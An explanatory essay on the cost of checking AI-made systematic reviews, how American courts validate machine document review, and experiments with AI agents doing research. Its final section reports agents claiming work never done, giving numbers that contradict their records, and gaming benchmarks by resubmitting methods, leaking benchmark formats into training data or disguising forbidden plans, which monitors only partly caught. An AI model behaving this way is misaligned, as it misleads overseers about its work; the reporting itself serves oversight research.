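Comparing AI systems with human teams is expensive because people have to do whole reviews just for the comparison. A guideline panel that only wants to use an AI's review can spend less by checking part of it. The cost depends mostly on whether the panel is checking that the studies in the review are right or that none are missing.

### Four ways to check one review

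Suppose a review's search returns 12,000 records, about the average for the twelve Cochrane reviews that otto-SR repeated. The review includes 60 studies and needs 150 data points from each, roughly the number per study in Gartlehner and colleagues' extraction study. *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* (McCreanor, Lum and colleagues, 2022) describes a review that also included 60 studies, for which the team opened 379 papers out of 5,942 records. At that rate, people would open about 800 papers for the review in our example.

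The screening times come from *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* (Shemilt, Khan and colleagues, 2016). The team recorded its hours while reviewing research on teaching medical students in British general practices. One person took a minute to judge a title and abstract, four minutes to obtain a paper and five to judge it against the criteria. Settling a disagreement took five minutes. The totals imply that the two screeners disagreed on 8.7 per cent of the abstracts and 23.6 per cent of the papers.

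In the *Supplementary Material* to their two-year evaluation, Kharawala and colleagues at Bridge Medical Consulting report that a person took three hours to extract the data from one publication and 45 minutes to check an AI's extraction. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to settle a disagreement over one extracted number, so the two minutes assumed below is a guess. The disagreement rate, 22.8 per cent, comes from comparing the two arms of the extraction study.

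The most thorough check is to have two people redo everything independently.

| Step | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judging abstracts | 12,000 × 2 people × 1 minute | 400 |
| Obtaining papers | 800 × 4 minutes | 53 |
| Judging papers | 800 × 2 people × 5 minutes | 133 |
| Settling screening disagreements | 1,232 × 5 minutes | 103 |
| Extracting data | 60 × 2 people × 3 hours | 360 |
| Settling extraction disagreements | 2,052 × 2 minutes | 68 |

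The total is about 1,120 hours, close to the median of 1,110 hours in the older study of labour. That median covers whole reviews, so some of the times used here are probably too long. McCreanor and colleagues cite a rate of 120 abstracts an hour from Cochrane's Handbook and a median of 308 an hour from a survey, while Kharawala and colleagues allow two minutes per abstract. The lowest estimate for manual extraction is 25 minutes per study. The total is about 490 hours with the fastest of these figures and about 1,520 with the slowest.

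The other three checks depend on how well the machine performs. Suppose it does as well as otto-SR did in its developers' tests, with 96.7 per cent recall, 97.9 per cent specificity and 93.1 per cent accuracy in extraction. It would then select 309 records, 58 of them eligible, and reject 11,691, two of them eligible.

A panel could limit its check to what the machine selected and extracted. One person opens the 309 papers, which takes 46 hours at nine minutes each, including the time to obtain them. The same person then checks the data from the 58 eligible studies, which takes another 44 hours, for a total of 90.

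The panel could instead run a second system and check only the disagreements. If the second system is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the two disagree on about 495 records and 1,200 data points. Resolving these takes 74 hours for the records and 40 for the data points, or 114 in total. This is more than checking one system's selections takes, because each system wrongly selects about 250 ineligible records and few of them are the same. But the check also finds nearly every eligible study that only one system missed.

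It is optimistic to assume that the two systems' errors are unrelated, especially if both use similar language models. If half of each system's errors also occur in the other, the check takes only 59 hours, because there are fewer disagreements to resolve. But the review would miss one eligible study, include about 125 ineligible ones and contain about 310 wrong numbers, and nobody would check any of these errors.

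Finally, the panel could read a random sample of the rejected records. Reading 1,500 abstracts takes 25 hours, and opening the 63 or so papers that look eligible takes another nine. A sample of that size has only a 24 per cent chance of containing at least one of the two missed studies.

| Check | Hours | Cost | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo everything in duplicate | 1,120 | £79,000 | Mistakes that both people make |
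| Check selected studies and their data | 90 | £6,300 | Both missed studies, and many of the values that the machine left out |
| Check disagreements between two systems | 114 | £8,000 | Anything both systems get wrong in the same way |
| Sample 1,500 rejected records | 34 | £2,400 | Usually both missed studies, and every error in the selected ones |

The costs use the average rate for Shemilt and colleagues' two screeners, £70.50 an hour in 2013 prices, which includes university overheads.

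Redoing the whole review doesn't guarantee a better one. A pair of reviewers as accurate as the one in otto-SR's tests would miss 11 of the 60 studies. The duplicate review is most useful when somebody compares it with the machine's and investigates the differences, which adds hours.

None of the four checks can find a study that the search did not return. Somebody has to design a new search to find it. In *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, the search tasks for one review took a median of 18.5 hours and a mean of 26.9. People then have to screen the records that the new search returns.

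### Why missing studies cost more to find

Checking that an included study belongs in the review means comparing the paper with the criteria, which takes about nine minutes. Confirming that nothing is missing requires a judgement on all 11,691 rejected records. One person would need 195 hours for the abstracts and 74 for the papers that might qualify, a total of 269 hours to find two studies. Sampling helps little in finding them, because a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one would require checking 78 per cent of the rejected records.

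Shemilt and colleagues compared several ways of screening 12,477 records for a real review, using the review team's logs and a simulation. With one screener, the team would have found 168 of the 169 eligible reports. A second screener, whose selections also went forward to full-text reading, found the last one. Based on the published times and costs, finding that report took an extra 252 hours and cost an extra £20,254.

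Ranking the records reduces the reading needed to find missing studies, up to a point. In the simulation, software learned from one screener's decisions and moved the likeliest records to the top of the list. The screener found 95 per cent of the eligible reports after reading a little over a third of the records, but would have had to read the large majority to find them all. A panel could rank an AI's rejected records in the same way and read from the top. Any studies still missed would be ones that the software also ranked low.

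Some missed studies matter very little. Shemilt and colleagues found that all nine reports missed by the cheaper methods had contributed only to a descriptive summary, and that leaving them out would have had a negligible effect on the findings. But that was one review of medical education, and it included many studies. In the blanket review, which pooled three trials, losing trial B nearly doubled the estimated benefit.

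Human reviewers spend most of their screening time on studies they exclude. In McCreanor and colleagues' review, 88 to 89 per cent of the estimated time for screening and finding papers went on those the team later excluded. An AI system saves screening time mostly by taking over this work, so a panel that insists on checking every exclusion loses much of the saving.

### What production costs

A common estimate for the cost of a human review is about $141,000. *Toward Automated Data Extraction According to Tabular Data Structure* gives this as an amount that labour costs "can reach", while *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* gives more than $140,000 as the average. Neither paper measured the cost. Shemilt and colleagues put the cost of conventional double screening for their review at £75,139, before any data extraction.

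Estimates in hours also vary. Duke University Libraries cites 1,139 hours from a 2001 publication, and *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) cites 881 from a 2018 case study. *Toward systematic review automation* calls a 1999 estimate of more than 1,000 hours outdated. *A transdisciplinary team approach to scoping reviews*, which covers a broader kind of review, estimates that automated screening would have saved about 800 hours, or 30 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 2,700 hours.

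Machines are much cheaper, though published evaluations report running times more often than fees. MDedge's *Large language models cut time cost guideline development* describes a test on the American Gastroenterological Association's guideline for Crohn's disease. The models screened 4,377 abstracts in 48 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours by hand. They kept 418 records, including all 25 relevant trials, so somebody still had to reject the other 393. At the $175 to $200 an hour quoted for expert screeners, screening by hand would cost about $2,300 to $2,600.

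AgentSLR's tests showed that model fees vary widely, but even a hypothetical $500 for a whole review would be less than half a per cent of $141,000. Almost all the cost of an AI-made review is therefore for the people who prepare and check it.

### Who measured the time saved

Reports of large time savings often leave out the time spent checking. *Leveraging AI for evidence synthesis* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that AI cut extraction time by more than 95 per cent. The AI took about five minutes for all the extractions, "before curation", compared with an estimated 25 minutes per study by hand. Another conference abstract, *AI Time and Motion*, reports that screening took 81.1 per cent less time when the AI worked alone, and 51.4 per cent less when a person supervised it. Supervised screening therefore took about two and a half times as long as unsupervised screening, and the person's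 work accounted for most of that time.

Abogunrin and colleagues, who work for the drug company Roche and the research firm Cytel, collected 25 studies of automation. Seventeen reported time savings of more than half. Fourteen of the 25 came from a database of conference presentations, and Abogunrin and colleagues warn that the results rely on self-reporting. None of the studies directly measured the effect on costs.

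In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 peer-reviewed studies comparing generative AI with people and found little evidence that the technology saves time. In one study, people took 644 minutes to design a set of searches, while ChatGPT took 5 and the search engine Perplexity took 57. But ChatGPT's searches missed 95 per cent of the relevant studies and Perplexity's missed 82 per cent. These were early tools, and purpose-built systems do better, but anyone checking a review based on such searches would have to start over, beginning with the search.

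Two sets of time measurements include checking. Gartlehner and colleagues reported a median saving of 41 minutes per study, and Kharawala and colleagues used their company's internal time-tracking.

| Stage | By hand | Machine and processing | Human check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One abstract | 2 min | 11 s | 51 s | 48% |
| One full text | 10 min | 2 min | 8 min | 2% |
| One extraction | 3 h | 25 min | 45 min | 61% |
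| Summary of one table | 8 h | 55 min* | 2 h 15 min | 63% |

(*The published breakdown lists 10 minutes of writing and 45 of processing, but the total counts only 20 of these 55 minutes. The breakdown also gives the saving on abstracts as 52 per cent, which is the share of the time still needed.)

The machine saved almost no time on full texts, because processing and checking a paper together took about as long as reading it by hand. Kharawala and colleagues timed a workflow they set up themselves, and their figures are round, so they are probably typical values rather than a log of each item.

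### When checking costs as much as the work

At Kharawala and colleagues' speeds, a person would take 322 hours to check every decision and number in the 12,000-record review: 170 for the abstracts, 107 for the 800 full texts and 45 for the extractions. The same three stages would take one person 713 hours by hand.

| Who does the work | Hours of work | Hours of checking | Checking as share of total |
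|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 713 | 322 | 31% |
| Machine, at the measured speeds | 88 | 322 | 78% |
| Machine, ten times faster | 9 | 322 | 97% |

Replacing the person with the machine cuts the total from 1,035 hours to 410. Then making the machine ten times faster only cuts it to 331. Even if the machine's work were instant and free, the team would save at most 55 per cent compared with one person working unchecked.

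Checking costs as much as doing the work by hand when

checking time = time by hand − machine and processing time

For this review, that is 713 − 88, or 625 hours, so the saving disappears if the checkers take about 1.9 times as long as Kharawala's did. The margin is wider if the alternative is Cochrane's usual pair of independent reviewers. There may be no margin for abstracts, because Kharawala's checkers spent 51 seconds on each machine decision, while Cochrane's Handbook allows 30 seconds for screening an abstract from scratch.

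Extraction has the widest margin, but *Toward Automated Data Extraction According to Tabular Data Structure* puts it at only about 20 per cent of the total time, so a 61 per cent saving on it shortens the whole review by about 12 per cent. If each publication has 150 data points, a 45-minute check allows 18 seconds for each, which leaves little time to look for values that the machine left out.

This check takes just as long when the machine is more accurate. At 93.1 per cent accuracy, the 9,000 data points contain 621 errors, and a checker who caught them all in 45 hours would find one about every four minutes. At 99.5 per cent, there would be 45 errors, or one an hour.

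## Machine document review in lawsuits: how courts validate it

Like the guideline panel, lawyers depend on exclusions they haven't read, but on a larger scale. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company must then search its own emails and files and hand over what is relevant, apart from privileged material such as advice from its lawyers. The opponent doesn't see what the company leaves out. A large case can involve millions of documents, and since 2012 American courts have let parties exclude most of them because software predicts that they are irrelevant.

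Lawyers call this technology-assisted review, or predictive coding. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, apparently the first court opinion to approve the method, describes how it works. A senior lawyer or a small team marks a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from these to predict how they would mark the rest. The lawyers then mark further samples until their marks and the predictions agree closely enough. Some programs give every document a score from 0 to 100, and the lawyers choose a cutoff below which documents are not read. In Peck's illustration, the documents scoring above 50 make up a fifth of the collection but include 97 per cent of the relevant ones.

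### Evidence against the older methods

The alternatives to machine review were keyword searches and reading every document. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword searching on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over an accident on the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway. Two lawyers defending the case wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

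Blair and Maron then drew random samples from documents that the searches had missed, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests scored, recall averaged 20 per cent and ranged from 3 to 79 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because the samples came only from parts of the database that seemed likely to contain relevant documents.

The lawyers had little reason to suspect that they were missing documents, because precision averaged 79 per cent and most of what they saw was relevant. The missing documents used words the lawyers had not searched for. Some called the accident an "event" or a "difficulty", and the people involved in it tended to choose these gentler terms. Blair and Maron spent a week tracing one device through five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

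Adding search terms to keep the number of results readable reduced recall, because a query finds a document only if the searcher thinks of every term and the document contains them all. If the searcher has a 0.7 chance of thinking of each term, and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing it, a query with five terms finds 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, of the relevant documents. More expert searchers might have done better, but when the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15 per cent against the paralegals' 11 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covered only one database. It took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why there were no others like it at the time.

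The evidence on how well people do when they read every document comes mostly from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Grossman and Cormack (2011) analysed the 2009 results in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, and found that two teams using technology-assisted review did better on recall, precision and F1 than the official assessors could have done by reading the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, recall was similar for the two methods and the software's advantage was mainly in precision. The human reviewers missed between 20 and 75 per cent of the relevant documents. In the software-assisted reviews, people read an average of 1.9 per cent of the collection.

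Two successful teams show what good software can do when skilled people use it, but Grossman and Cormack cautioned that such reviews vary in quality. The overview of the 2011 track, which eDiscovery Daily Blog quotes, was also favourable, describing the recall of several participants as about as high as existing methods could reasonably measure. That description reflects the limits of measurement as well as the performance of the software, because people decide which documents count as relevant, and they disagree. Peck cites a study by Roitblat and others in which human reviewers agreed on only about 70 to 75 per cent of documents.

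### From first approval to routine use

In the Da Silva Moore case, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination. MSL had more than three million emails to search. Both sides accepted predictive coding but disagreed about how MSL should use it.

MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000. The plaintiffs objected, and Peck refused to fix a cut-off before anyone knew how many important documents ranked below it. He approved the rest of the plan. MSL's senior lawyers would mark a random sample of 2,399 emails and other selected documents to train the software, then check its results over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Finally, they would read another random sample of 2,399 from the discarded emails. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document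 it read in this process, including those it considered irrelevant.

The figure of 2,399 comes from the usual formula for estimating a percentage to within two points with 95 per cent confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

A small correction for the size of the collection reduces this to 2,399. In a collection of three million emails, a margin of two points still amounts to 60,000 emails.

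In *Plaintiff Objections*, filed in February 2012, the plaintiffs argued that the evidence on predictive coding would have proved unreliable if Peck had required the parties to present it formally. They also objected that nobody had limited the number of relevant emails allowed in the final sample. Peck replied that the acceptable number would depend on which emails turned up. One very damaging email might mean retraining the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. He said MSL did not have to certify its production as complete, since no lawyer could honestly do so for three million emails, whatever the search method. He based his approval on the parties' agreement, the number of emails, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost, and MSL's openness. A district judge upheld his opinion in April 2012, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer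 Software For Assessing Relevancy* (2012).

The well-known ruling was a limited test of the method because the parties had already agreed to use the software, and Peck had recommended it in a magazine article four months earlier.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck called it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let a party use the software. But he also acknowledged that courts were split on how much the party has to reveal about the process, as Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use the software, but the city did not want to, and Peck declined to force it. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the three rulings made the software acceptable, then routine, and then a choice for the party that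 has to hand over the documents.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

None of these rulings set out a general test of whether a review had found enough, but Gilbert (2018) did in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about competition in the chicken industry. The order also bears the name of Maura Grossman, co-author of the TREC analysis. The court had appointed her as special master, a neutral expert who settles technical disputes.

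A party that believes it has finished its review divides its documents into three piles and takes a random sample from each. The sample sizes below come from the order, and the other numbers are invented.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 140,000 | 500 | 15 | 4,200 |
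| Discarded by the software, unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 |

The estimated recall is 54,000 ÷ 66,200, or 82 per cent.

The party mixes the 3,000 sampled documents, and a lawyer who knows the case marks each one as relevant or not without knowing which pile it came from. The opponent receives a list of the documents with the lawyer's marks, the recall estimate, and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that the review missed, unless it is privileged. If the two sides can't agree that the review is substantially complete, the special master decides, and either side can appeal to the court.

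The order describes a recall of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. A party that relies entirely on human reviewers must pass the same test, with 2,500 documents drawn from those the reviewers rejected. *Validation Protocol Order* (Leonard, 2020), from another federal case, uses very similar wording.

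The protocol assumes that the collection is complete. If a party uses keywords to narrow its files before the review starts, the relevant documents it loses can't appear in any sample. If the keywords caught 75 per cent of the relevant documents in this example, overall recall would be about 61 per cent. A party can also overestimate what its keywords caught, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study did when they thought they had found 75 per cent. A systematic review has the same weakness when reviewers test the screening but not the search.

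### The elusion test

A simpler test samples only the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of these that are in fact relevant.

Suppose the lawyers have found 4,800 relevant documents and the software has discarded 100,000. They read 1,500 of the discarded ones, chosen at random, and find that three are relevant. Then

estimated number missed = 100,000 × 3 ÷ 1,500 = 200

estimated recall = 4,800 ÷ (4,800 + 200) = 96%

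Three is a small number to base an estimate on. The standard "exact" 95 per cent interval for 3 in 1,500 runs from 0.04 to 0.58 per cent, so the number missed could be from about 40 to 580, and recall could be from about 89 to 99 per cent. Finding 12 relevant documents in a sample of 6,000 would narrow the range for recall to between 93 and 98 per cent.

The calculation also depends on how accurately the lawyer reads the sample. If the lawyer wrongly marks one irrelevant document in a hundred as relevant, the sample will contain about 18 "relevant" documents instead of three. The estimated number missed rises to 1,200, and estimated recall falls to 80 per cent, although the review is no worse. Such errors may be one reason the Broiler Chicken order accepts recall of 70 to 80 per cent.

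Errors in the other direction are harder for the opponent to detect. The lawyer works for the party that wants to finish, and can mark doubtful documents as irrelevant. In a plain elusion test, the lawyer also knows that the software has rejected every document in the sample. The Broiler Chicken order removes that clue by mixing the piles, but it doesn't give the opponent copies of the documents the lawyer marked irrelevant, whereas MSL had agreed to provide such copies. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a case in which Uber was demanding documents, and the court let it inspect samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity because the relevance of such material can be "a subjective question".

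Repeating the test can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose a review has missed 400 relevant documents, and the parties have agreed that it passes if a sample of 1,500 contains three or fewer relevant ones. The review has a 15 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 48 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A new sample is a fair test only if the party has improved the review since the last one.

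For systematic reviews, a larger problem is that eligible studies are rare. In the 12,000-record review costed earlier, the machine found 58 of the 60 eligible studies and rejected 11,691 records. Suppose somebody reads 1,500 of the rejected records and finds no eligible study. That could still happen if 21 studies were missing, so recall could be as low as 73 per cent. A lawyer who has already found 4,800 relevant documents learns much more about recall from a sample of the same size.

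### Generative AI as the reviewer

Older software learns from documents that lawyers have marked. With a large language model, lawyers instead write instructions describing what is relevant, and the model returns a recommendation for each document, with quoted passages and a reason.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used such a tool, Relativity aiR, on 204,444 documents selected by 25 keyword searches. The AI made the final decision on relevance, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword filtering and to order LinkedIn to run the AI on all the files of 19 people and disclose its elusion estimates, error rates and number of human checkers.

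Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in California, refused all three requests in June 2026. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn to disclose that it was using such software, and it had done so. Beeler applied a rule from a 2024 ruling, *Taylor v. Google*, under which the plaintiffs could see the test results only if they identified a specific gap in what LinkedIn had handed over. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the party that holds the discarded documents can measure elusion. The plaintiffs can still look for gaps, for example by checking whether emails they already have from other sources are missing from LinkedIn's documents.

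DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck co-wrote after retiring from the bench, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use, so Beeler did not have to rule on it. Her order also does not bind other courts.

Two other cases in the same federal district went differently within a week. On 2 July, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, which concerned the older kind of software, the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. On 7 July, the court approved an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras* (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026). Each side must name the AI model and version it uses, disclose its instructions to the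 model, and report any change to them within three business days. It must also sample the documents that the AI discards, and the parties expect elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant, to be no higher than 3 per cent.

A party can meet that limit and still miss many of the relevant documents, so an elusion rate means little until it is converted into recall. In the elusion example above, 3 per cent of the 100,000 discarded documents would be 3,000, and recall would be only 62 per cent. If less than 3 per cent of a collection is relevant, a party could discard the whole collection and stay within the limit.

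The agreement to disclose the instructions surprised eDiscovery Today, because lawyers could claim them as confidential work. Berman and colleagues, who write for the law firm Paul Hastings, advise clients to make that claim. But an opponent who can't see the instructions can't tell whether the AI was applying the right definition of relevance. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the Cerebras parties with the plaintiffs in Schulte, who had not secured such terms in advance.

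British courts have been more cautious so far. In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal considered it suitable for helping human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether it would scale to a case that complex.

### What lawsuits have and reviews lack

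American courts accepted machine review without proof that any particular program was accurate. They could do so partly because the other side had a strong reason to look for faults. The plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore wanted emails that might win their case, so they hired their own consultant and challenged the 40,000-document cut-off, which Peck then rejected. Several of them had worked for the company and probably knew where to look. A systematic review seldom has such an opponent. A manufacturer may object if a review leaves out a favourable trial, but usually only after publication and without seeing the list of rejected records. Patients who would have benefited from the trial's inclusion will probably never learn that it was left out.

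A lawsuit also has a judge who can order more work. Peck accepted seven rounds of training on condition that he could require more if the software was still giving strange results. Editors and guideline panels can send a systematic review back, but they do not usually hear from two sides with access to the same evidence.

Finally, the law requires reasonable effort in proportion to what is at stake. Under the federal rules, a lawyer signs a statement that the response follows a reasonable inquiry, and an imperfect search can meet that standard. Systematic reviewers have no agreed standard of this kind, so CESAR took its screening limits from a survey. Copying the courts' figure of 70 to 80 per cent would be unwise, because many of the documents missed in a lawsuit repeat others, whereas each trial contributes its own patients. In the blanket review, missing trial B alone would have nearly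 doubled the estimated benefit.

Outsiders can check a review's rejected records more easily than the emails a company discards in a lawsuit. The emails are private, and some are privileged, but the records are mostly titles and abstracts that anyone can look up. A team could publish the whole list with the AI's reason for each rejection, so that outsiders could draw their own samples. A guideline panel could also give the review an opposing party, as in a lawsuit, by paying a second team for each eligible study it finds on the list. An independent methodologist could rule on disputed studies.

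## AI agents doing open-ended research: what carries over

Courts and review teams can check what a machine left out because someone has written down what it should include. Much research starts without such a definition, and a scientist tries something and changes the plan when the result disappoints. AI agents now do some of this research, and recent experiments show which methods of checking a review would also help people supervise the agents.

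### Unpublished papers as a test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as conference referees would. Using an unpublished paper protects against contamination, as does using a review still in progress.

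They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, from a team including the UK AI Security Institute, asked how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other, from a team at the University of Toronto, aimed to detect shifts in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and web access.

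The authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. In an earlier survey, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' research decisions were the problem. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small or artificial tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this step "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

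The agents also had warnings from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviewers might be able to recognise good research, but they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Including the original authors' papers among the drafts would show whether the AI reviewer can tell good research from bad.

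Two papers are a small sample. Agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of cases. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, a bias they disclose. However, a rerun of the Toronto question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

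### Conditions without an answer

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested more questions by narrowing each one. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past posts at US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. For each follow-up, the scientists set the conditions a successful paper had to meet, and the agents saw these conditions before starting. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the conditions on integrity, most often by claiming work the agent had never done or by giving numbers that contradicted its own records.

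The first result partly reflects strict marking. A paper with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions would have only a 21 per cent chance of meeting them all. The integrity failures are more worrying. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misrepresentation in their agents' final papers. They had told the lead agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. Lee and colleagues also applied a wider test, which a paper fails if its text, code and protocol disagree.

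The judge was an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models under test. Astra's papers passed the integrity conditions more often than any other model's (11 times out of 15). The judge may be lenient towards work like its own, although it failed all 15 of Astra's papers overall. Judging took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper, while producing the papers took 1,943 hours.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents also chose what to study. Two AI models from other developers reviewed each paper twice and rated the question. These reviewers could search the web but saw neither the code nor the data. They could judge whether a question sounded worthwhile, but they would have missed most of the faults that Lee and colleagues found, which appear only when someone compares a paper with its records.

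### Experiments with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a much narrower task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. The ten behaviours studied include deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

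The team gives three reasons for choosing these. Public benchmarks already measure them, progress is limited by researchers' time, and the work is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark shows whether a fix works. The last reason comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy ones like those Cotra wanted to practise on. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because nobody would notice an agent's errors.

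For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, which the software froze before any results came in. Another AI model compared the paper with the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (score − score before training) ÷ (1 − score before training)

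The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.33.

For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For seven of them, the team had 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the team's figure of $4 per agent per hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

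The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not see a score and try again. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts per behaviour. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four human ideas would be only about 1.0 above it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they dropped "reliably" from the title and described the human ideas as "one-shot".

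Their check for side effects shows how a reviewer's habits can help with experiments. The program rejected a method only if it clearly worsened general ability. With 200 test prompts, that meant a drop in instruction-following of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The chosen method passed for all ten behaviours, but instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no real effect, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times, though the true odds are less extreme because the runs share test prompts and some models. A meta-analysis also considers results together, so it can detect an effect that is unclear in each result alone.

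The team also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The count includes only cases the monitor caught, and its recall is unknown. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, confirmed each flagged case.

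### Testing what people understand

Somebody still has to approve experiments when agents produce more of them than anyone can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people who approve AI-made research understand it. The paper cites Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development. Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise the work and approve the output, but not to understand it.

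Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, study it, and question the people responsible, at short notice, for up to about ninety minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. The questions would cover the design, code, process, findings and analysis, and someone in the room would have to give an adequate answer on every important aspect. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team understood it. Repeated failures would suspend that unit's right to release.

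If a share *f* of the work would fail, and auditors pick at random, the number of audits needed for a probability *D* of finding at least one failure is

ln(1 − D) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

If the failure rate is 10 per cent, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one failure. A 99 per cent chance at a failure rate of 5 per cent requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's time.

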